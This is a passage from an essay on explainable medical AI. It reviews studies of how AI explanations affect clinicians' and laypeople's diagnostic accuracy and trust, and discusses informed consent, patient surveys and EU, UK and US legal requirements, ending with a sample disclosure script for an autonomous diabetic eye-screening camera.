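The more persuasive forms helped more when the AI was right and did more harm when it was wrong. Written explanations did best overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If it had been right only half the time, they would have lowered accuracy by almost four points. The overall differences between the forms could be due to chance, but wrong written explanations did more harm than wrong predictions alone, and that difference was statistically significant.

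The written explanations rarely included invented features. More often, they applied ambiguous criteria to unclear images, such as describing a harmless but unusual mole as asymmetrical. A layperson has no basis for disputing that description, as a dermatologist might. Participants followed the language model's correct predictions more than correct predictions shown with heatmaps or similar images, especially when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

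In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors named the skin disease in each of 12 photographs, choosing from hundreds of possibilities. Without AI, they got 11.5% right. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with predictions alone and by 17.7 with written explanations. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reported that clinicians performed best with predictions alone, but the difference between the two forms in the preprint could easily have been due to chance.

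Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. That may be part of the reason, but the doctors were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would be wrong both times and appear to have resisted the advice. The researchers also tested 320 medical students on the same task and found that they were more likely than the doctors to be right only when the AI was. This supports the role of expertise, but it has a similar weakness, because people who know less also find fewer correct answers on their own.

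One clear benefit of written explanations was that the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08. This could help patients if doctors who feel unsure refer them to a specialist.

The experiments also varied whether participants made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy, but when doctors saw the AI's prediction and written explanation first, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

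### Brain scans and the cost of ignoring good advice

Doctors can also harm patients by rejecting correct advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 participants in ten countries to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and marks on the scan. The study appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. Fifty of the participants were radiologists, and 75 were trainees or doctors from other specialties (Yesil, 2026, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*). The AI was right in 80% of cases.

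Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting correct advice, which was associated with high uncertainty, reduced accuracy more than following wrong advice did. The marked scans reduced this under-reliance and improved performance, particularly in difficult cases with bleeding.

Part of this result may come from how often the AI was right. For example, a reader might get correct advice on 40 of 50 scans and wrong advice on the other ten. If she rejects 10% of the correct advice and follows 30% of the wrong advice, she makes four errors of under-reliance and three of over-reliance, even though she is three times as likely to make an error when the advice is wrong. Real programs are often right more than 80% of the time, so under-reliance could cause an even larger share of the errors in a hospital. Over-reliance can still harm the patients whose scans the program misreads.

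Yesil also reports an odds ratio of 1.84 for accuracy with correct, explained advice compared with no AI. The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If readers without AI were right about 80% of scans, this ratio would correspond to about 88%. But the ratio includes the benefit of the prediction itself and leaves out the cases where the advice was wrong. Explained advice did not make reading significantly faster, perhaps because participants took time to check the marks.

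### Why some studies find benefits and others don't

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) screened 778 articles published before late March 2023 and found only ten that measured how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five studies, could rise or fall depending on the explanation in two, and showed no clear effect in the other three. One study had only two doctors, and another didn't report how many clinicians took part. None of the ten tried to establish how much trust would have been appropriate.

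One experiment in the review did look at errors. Naiseh and colleagues studied 41 doctors and pharmacists using AI recommendations for chemotherapy. Participants accepted more recommendations when explanations came with them, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. In an earlier study by the same team, some participants skipped explanations because they seemed too long or irrelevant, and others used them only to confirm what they already thought.

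Explanations can raise trust without a clear improvement in performance. For *Describe or Direct?* (2026), O'Callahan, Sitters and colleagues had 20 medical imaging students fix problems in staff rosters with an AI's help. The students trusted explanations that proposed a solution more than ones that only described the problem, but the number of failed attempts and the time they took did not differ significantly. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations increased clinicians' trust and confidence, but the improvement in their accuracy was not statistically significant.

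A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find that explanations significantly improved accuracy among 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. But 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations, while 34 did better and 22 stayed the same. A hospital that looked only at the average would miss that explanations were making some of its doctors less accurate.

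Explanations may help most when readers can check a clue that they might not have found alone. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, included in the review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, marks on chest X-rays made internal and emergency medicine doctors more accurate but did not significantly help radiologists. The non-specialists presumably knew enough to recognise an abnormality once it was marked, whereas the radiologists had often seen it already. Members of the public can look where the AI points, but they can't tell whether it has described the mole correctly. The dermatologists' small improvement suggests that specialists can sometimes benefit too.

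How easy the clue is to check also matters. A mark on a head scan shows the reader where to look for blood. A heatmap over the lungs is much less useful for deciding between pneumonia and heart failure, because both affect the lungs. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies and found a similar pattern. Heatmaps and related methods often improved clinicians' opinions of a program, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used similar cases or medical concepts were associated with improvements in both. However, Ud Din and colleagues consider this kind of research "methodologically fragile".

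The format of a language model's advice affects physicians' diagnoses. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice: a standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that physicians did best with step-by-step reasoning, while lists of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Each group had only 23 to 30 physicians, so the ranking could change in a larger trial.

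This result is surprising because a model's written steps often fail to describe its computation. But a doctor can check each step against the scan to find mistakes, whether or not the model used that step to reach its answer. A list of diagnoses gives her less to check and may make a wrong suggestion look carefully considered. The experiment therefore supports treating a model's reasons as arguments to test, and it is some evidence against the fear that visible reasoning always encourages doctors to defer to the model.

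### Showing how the program did on similar patients

Showing people an AI's record may help them more than explaining its reasoning. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study in which 272 participants saw an AI's performance presented in one of five ways. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong.

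The participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system better. This fits Shen's view that people need evidence about how a model behaves, and it suggests that explanations shouldn't be judged by whether users feel they understand the system. The study's summary doesn't identify the participants as clinicians, so hospitals should test the method on their own staff before relying on it.

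An eye clinic could try it with the program from the earlier example, which found 86% of retinopathy cases overall but only 50% in patients with cataracts. A family doctor who sees "negative" and "86% sensitivity" may reassure a patient with cataracts. If the screen instead shows that the program missed half of the earlier retinopathy cases in patients with cataracts, the doctor has a good reason to refer the patient anyway and doesn't need to interpret a heatmap.

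The method requires enough earlier patients to produce a meaningful figure, and someone has to decide which of them count as similar. The clinic also has to know which results were wrong. If nobody examines the patients the camera clears, the clinic will record missed cases as correct results.

### Keeping the skill that checking requires

A clinician can't catch a program's errors without the knowledge to recognise them. In the example of 100 cases, the clinician without explanations catches eight of the program's 20 errors and rejects four pieces of correct advice, so she makes 84 correct decisions. If years of working with AI left her able to catch only four errors, and she still rejected as much correct advice, she would make 80 correct decisions, the same number as the program alone.

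The colonoscopy studies described earlier make this a reasonable worry, though only one of them found a decline. If lost skill caused all of that decline, endoscopists working without AI would find precancerous growths in 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients.

These studies measured how well endoscopists find growths without help, which is only part of checking a program. Endoscopists also have to decide whether the software is wrong when it marks a harmless fold, and an explanation might help with that. If the software misses a growth, there is no mark to explain, and only someone still searching the whole image will find it. A loss of searching skill would therefore be particularly serious, and better explanations would not make up for it.

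Trainees may never develop the skill. Hanhart and Zohar argue that AI gradually removes the conditions in which doctors learn to make independent judgements. They do not measure this effect, but it is plausible for a trainee who always sees the program's answer before forming her own, and she would look competent as long as the program was right.

Telling doctors to be more critical of AI probably won't solve the problem. Hanhart and Zohar cite a review by Norman and colleagues, who found that general training in cognitive biases or reflection does not consistently improve diagnosis. Asking doctors to identify which features of a case support their leading diagnosis and which count against it does help, because it makes them use what they know about the disease. To check a program, doctors also need to know where it tends to fail, which ordinary clinical experience doesn't teach them.

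A hospital could ask clinicians to record their own reading of a random share of cases before they see the AI's. This would give them regular practice, and the hospital could count how often they abandon a correct diagnosis or keep a wrong one after seeing the AI's reading. The extra readings would take time and reduce the savings from AI. A family doctor who uses an eye camera has no photograph-reading skill to lose, but the ophthalmologists who audit the camera's results do, and they need to keep grading ordinary photographs as well as those the camera refers.

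## Deciding what patients must be told

A clinic that audits its eye camera may know how often and in which patients the camera misses disease, and who is responsible for checking. It still has to decide how much of this to tell a patient before taking the photograph, and whether it owes her a reason for her result even though neither the nurse nor the family doctor can give one.

*Informed consent* is a patient's free agreement to an examination or treatment, based on enough information to decide. Critics of black-box AI think a doctor who can't explain its recommendation can't supply that information. Defenders reply that patients never needed to know how a tool works to give consent.

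### The case for owing patients an explanation

Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who holds that respecting a patient's dignity and autonomy "requires being able to explain medical diagnosis or treatment recommendation". The argument rests on the doctor's role as an adviser. When more than one treatment is possible, patients should choose according to what matters to them. Doctors help by explaining why each option is available and why they favour one. A doctor who doesn't know why a program chose a treatment can't advise the patient on it, only repeat the recommendation.

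Recommendations can also contain unstated value judgements. An eye clinic can treat advanced diabetic retinopathy with repeated injections into the eye or with a laser. The laser needs fewer visits but can reduce side vision, while the injections are risky for people who stop coming. A program might recommend injections because it learned from patients who kept all their appointments. A lorry driver who can't get a day off every month needs to know that, or he may agree to a treatment that doesn't suit his life.

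Critics add that an explanation can help a patient accept an unwelcome diagnosis or continue a treatment that has side effects. That is plausible, but much of that help comes from explaining the disease and the evidence for the treatment, which a doctor can do without knowing how a program reached its output.

Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, extends the worry about patients' trust in doctors to their whole conversation. The cardiologist Eric Topol predicts that AI will relieve doctors of clerical work and give them more time for patients, but Hatherley argues that it is more likely to harm empathy, understanding and communication as well as trust. Topol could be right about software that writes up the notes, which may free some time for talking, and Hatherley about software that chooses the treatment, which takes over part of what the doctor and patient used to talk about.

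### The reply from risks, benefits and alternatives

Defenders of black-box AI reply that consent has always depended on patients knowing a procedure's risks, benefits and alternatives, not how it works. A medicine leaflet, for example, lists side effects but leaves out most of the chemistry.

Blackman and Veerapen compare black-box AI with two kinds of diagnosis. Doctors call a disease *idiopathic* when nobody knows its cause, and they make a *diagnosis of exclusion* by ruling out the other possibilities. Patients consent to treatment after both, and Blackman and Veerapen found no published objections to this, so they suspect a double standard for AI.

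The comparison shows that a patient can consent without knowing what caused her disease, but not that she can consent without knowing the grounds for the diagnosis. A doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list the diseases she ruled out and the tests she used, and the patient can ask about a disease that isn't on the list. A black box's output alone gives the patient nothing similar to question.

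Blackman and Veerapen argue that doctors don't need an explanation of a program that recommends treatments. If a doctor has other knowledge to weigh against the output, she can explain her own reasons to the patient. If she has none, she couldn't judge the program's explanation and would have to go by evidence that the program is reliable. But many doctors are in between. The lorry driver's specialist, for example, knows both treatments well but doesn't know why the program prefers injections for him. It would help her to learn that the program aims for the best eyesight in patients who attend every month. The maker could say this in the documentation without anyone tracing the calculation. The driver's case therefore calls for transparency about the program's goal more than for an explanation of its output.

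However, Blackman and Veerapen's defence may not cover the eye camera. They find the case against *autonomous* black boxes compelling, and mainly defend programs that a clinician uses alongside other information.

### Three decisions for one patient

A woman with diabetes may face three decisions, and the two arguments do better at different points.

Before the photograph is taken, the patient chooses between the camera examination and seeing an eye doctor. She needs to know what the program looks for, how often it misses disease, and how long she would wait to see the eye doctor. Knowing the program's parameters would not help her choose, so the defenders are right about this decision, even though the camera is autonomous.

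If the result is "refer", she decides whether to go. She may well ask what is wrong with her eyes, and the family doctor can't tell her. She can still choose sensibly, because a needless appointment would be only a minor inconvenience. But someone who sees perfectly well may not believe the result alone, and a photograph with a haemorrhage marked on it might convince her. A clinic could test this by comparing attendance between patients who get only the result and patients who also get the marked photograph.

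At the eye clinic, the patient may have to choose a treatment. By then a specialist has examined her and can explain what the examination showed, so the camera's opacity no longer matters much. The danger is that the specialist only appears to give her own opinion. Ankolekar (2026) points out that a clinician who has already deferred to a program may just pass on its conclusion, and cites a study in which incorrect AI suggestions made radiologists more likely to misread mammograms, whatever their experience. The patient can't detect this from the explanation, which may be fluent and sincere. She would learn more by asking whether the specialist looked at the scan before seeing the program's answer.

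### Whether the doctor has to mention AI

Doctors don't tell patients about every piece of software they use, and few patients would want to hear about a program that sharpens X-rays. Hatherley has argued that clinicians have no general ethical duty to disclose their use of machine learning, partly because such a duty could help others avoid accountability. For example, a hospital might respond to a complaint about a bad program by pointing to a form that told the patient it would be used.

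That is a good reason not to substitute disclosure for testing, but it doesn't show that patients can do without disclosure. English and Scottish courts ask whether a risk is *material* when deciding whether a doctor should have disclosed it. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered a woman with diabetes whose doctor had not warned her about a danger of vaginal birth. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this patient would.

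The case was about the risks of treatment, but the same test works reasonably well for AI. Patients may assume that an eye doctor is doing the eye camera's job, and the camera has its own pattern of errors, so most people in the patient's position would want to know about it. The image-sharpening software, by contrast, doesn't change who reads the X-ray or what the patient could choose instead.

### What patients say they want

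Surveys suggest that most people think it matters whether AI is used in their care. In the US, 72% of adults think it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about its use (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*), and just over half feel they have little or no control over it (Gleeson, 2026, *53% of US adults feel they have no say*).

King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) describes a survey that asked 2,093 adults about four uses of AI, including reading X-rays and writing up appointments. For each use, between 58% and 63% wanted the health service to tell patients in advance and let them opt out. Another 16% to 18% wanted patients to be told in advance but without an opt-out. The publication also cites a Patients Association finding that only 10% of patients say they were clearly told when AI was used.

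People also want a clinician involved. In a Pew survey covered by *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment. In *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, Vaidya (2026) reported on a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI decisions than providers assume. Their main condition was human oversight.

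It is less clear how much oversight they want. In the King's College London survey, 36% said a professional must always review AI decisions about their care, while 27% would accept unreviewed decisions for minor conditions and 23% would accept them once AI had proved as accurate as professionals. If an approved AI system disagreed with their doctor, 55% wanted a second doctor to review the diagnosis, and only 9% wanted to hear about the disagreement and decide for themselves. Most people would apparently rather have a good procedure for settling such a dispute than be given the evidence to settle it themselves.

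Many respondents were answering about situations they had never been in. Only 8% of the British sample knew of a clinician using an AI chatbot during their own consultation, and 54% of that group were comfortable with it. Among everyone else, 24% expected that they would be comfortable. The people with experience may already have been keener on AI, but the gap is a reason not to use the surveys to predict what patients will refuse.

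British evidence is mixed on how much people value explanations of AI. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the UK medicines regulator, published its research in June 2026. It included focus groups with a total of 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability. They wanted plain language, a person to talk to and a way to opt out, and they cared more about who is accountable for harm than about technical explainability. But in a poll of 2,214 adults, explainability was among the top priorities for regulation, along with safety and accountability.

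The poll is the better guide to how common a view is, while the focus groups better show what people mean by it. A person who ticks "explainability" may want to know why a model weighted one pixel above another, but she could equally want someone to explain her diagnosis. People who sent in questions for the Commission's public meeting called for clear communication rather than technical detail, which supports the second reading. After further work with the public, Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026) again found that accuracy and human oversight were essential to public support, as reported in *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care*. The Commission's final report added openness about when and how AI is used, according to *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*.

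Doctors and patients may also prefer different kinds of explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a study that used clinical scenarios, with some participants standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, such as how high blood sugar damages blood vessels in the retina. Patients reported being significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, such as "without these two haemorrhages, the program would not have referred you".

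However, the skin-image experiments with the public showed that satisfaction with an explanation is a poor reason to choose it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes how a doctor whose patient arrives convinced of a wrong diagnosis must both find the right one and talk the patient out of the wrong one. A clinic that gives patients explanations written by a language model could create the same problem.

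### When honesty lowers trust

Patients may trust a doctor less if the doctor mentions using AI. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, participants trusted a doctor working alone most, a doctor using a conventional risk calculator less, and a doctor using AI least. They were also more likely to follow advice based on the risk calculator than advice based on AI. The researchers suggest that people may be wary of the label "AI" but still want doctors to use tools that combine complex information.

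If a clinic called its AI program a "risk tool", patients would probably trust it more, but for a reason unrelated to whether it works. The name would also hide the use of AI, which most patients say they want to know about.

It would be better to change how doctors use AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports two experiments in which people trusted a decision less when AI had already suggested a diagnosis to the doctor than when it had only supplied extra analyses or images. Some feared that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, and the mammogram study shows that this can happen. A radiologist who reads the scan before consulting the program can tell the patient so, which gives the patient a relevant reason for trust.

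The family doctor with an eye camera can't offer this reassurance because she can't read the photograph. But the full uptake in the ACCESS trial suggests that lower trust doesn't necessarily lead patients to refuse, although people who join a trial may be more willing than most.

### What the law requires

**The EU's AI Act** counts an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval before sale, which would normally include an eye camera. Article 13 requires the output to be interpretable to the clinic, as mentioned earlier, and requires instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires effective oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override a result and stop the system. They don't have to regrade every photograph, so a clinic could probably comply by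 letting a nurse refer any patient with symptoms, whatever the result, and giving a named doctor the authority to suspend the camera. This would not satisfy the 36% of people in the British survey who want a professional to review every decision.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists separately, including sorting emergency patients by urgency, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

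Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role AI played in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only to the separately listed uses, and only when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person thinks have harmed their health, safety or rights. A patient whom a program placed at the back of an emergency queue could invoke it, but a patient who got a result from an eye camera generally could not, because the camera is high-risk as a medical device and not as a listed use. Since the right depends on that classification, it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

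**EU data protection law** already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with legal or similarly significant effects is fully automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data about her would have changed the result might be enough, but a formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If the company claims trade secrecy, it has to show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

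The court's suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, the kind that patients in the November study found satisfying. It is easy to give for a credit score based on income and age. But an ordinary neural network that reads photographs works from pixels, and it would be useless to tell a patient that she would have received an all-clear if a few thousand pixels had been brighter. A program with separate lesion detectors, like IDx-DR, could do better by naming the lesions without which the result would have been an all-clear.

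It is unsettled whether an eye camera's result counts as a fully automated decision of this kind. The patient decides whether to see a specialist, which suggests it doesn't. But no doctor reviews an all-clear, and she could lose her sight if it is wrong. The same court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, and a patient could argue that her family doctor relies on the camera in the same way.

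**US law** exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, so its maker doesn't need FDA clearance. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, one condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely primarily on it. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language description of the software's logic or methods, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends showing the professional the patient information used and pointing out anything important that is missing.

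Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption, however good its explanations are. IDx-DR, which analyses photographs of the eye, therefore counts as a device and had to go through a trial. A program that suggests antidepressants from a patient's records might qualify. The exemption assumes that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will catch the bad ones, but the experiment with biased pneumonia predictions gives some reason to doubt this. A hospital should ask for outside tests of exempt software too, since the FDA may never have examined it.

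None of these rules requires an interpretable model.

| Rule | Explanation | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk medical devices (from August 2028) | The clinic must be able to interpret the output, but the patient has no right to reasons | Required, including accuracy and limits |
| AI Act, Article 86 (in practice from December 2027) | Required on request, for listed uses such as emergency triage | Not enough by itself |
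| EU data protection law, as interpreted in 2025 | Required on request, for fully automated decisions with significant effects | A formula or full technical description is not enough |
| US exemption for decision software | The clinician must be able to review the basis, or the software is regulated as a device | Recommended, in plain language |

Patients in Britain have no general right to opt out of AI in their care. According to King's College London, the National Health Service must tell patients when AI processes their personal data, usually through a privacy notice on a website, but it doesn't have to let them refuse AI that helps clinicians deliver care. A clinic with an eye camera can easily offer an opt-out, because it can give patients an ordinary referral instead. An opt-out is harder to arrange for a program that ranks everybody in a queue.

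### A disclosure for the eye camera

The left column below is a complete disclosure that a nurse could read aloud before taking the photographs. It uses the accuracy measured in the IDx-DR trial and assumes that 5% of the clinic's patients have retinopathy that needs referral. A clinic should replace these figures with its own once it has enough data.

| What the nurse says | Why she says it |
|---|---|
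| "A computer program will check photographs of your eyes for damage from diabetes. No eye doctor will look at them today." | The patient may assume that a person reads the photographs, and most people want to know if AI does. |
| "In its trial, the program found 87 of every 100 people who had damage that needed a specialist." | She can't weigh the risk of a missed case without a figure, and "very accurate" could mean anything. |
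| "If your result is clear, there is still a chance of about 7 in 1,000 that you have this damage, so please come back in a year." | This is the chance that applies to her after an all-clear. The trial figure alone might lead her to think it was 13 in 100. |
| "If the program refers you, please go. About one in three people with that result have the damage." | She needs a reason to attend and a reason not to panic. |
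| "The program doesn't give reasons. The eye doctor will examine you and explain what she finds." | It stops staff from guessing at a reason, and tells her who can answer the question. |
| "It doesn't check for glaucoma or other eye diseases. If you notice new floating spots, a shadow or any change in your sight, tell us at once, even if your result was clear." | A clear result could otherwise persuade her to ignore a symptom. |
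| "If the photographs aren't good enough, we will book you an appointment with an eye doctor." | The Boston cameras got no readable picture in 28% of cases, and these patients still need an examination. |
| "You can see an eye doctor instead of using the program. The wait is about six weeks." | Consent requires a real alternative, including its drawbacks. The clinic should give its actual waiting time. |
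| "Our diabetes nurse, Ruth Bailey, books the appointments and deals with any problem. This is her number." | The focus groups put accountability ahead of technical detail, and a patient can't hold a program to a promise. |

The disclosure leaves out the AUROC, the number of parameters and how the network learned, because none of these would change a patient's decision. The clinic can put them on a web page for anyone curious. If the company keeps the photographs to train its next model, the nurse needs to say so, and say whether the patient can refuse. In the King's College London survey, 47% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI training on health records that could identify them, and 36% were uncomfortable even if the records could not identify them.

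The patient may not understand the words the nurse reads aloud. Ankolekar reports that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty with health information. The nurse can check by asking the patient to say in her own words what a clear result would mean, and what she would do if a shadow appeared in her vision three months later. If the patient says a clear result means her eyes are healthy, the nurse should go back to the sentence about glaucoma before taking the photographs.
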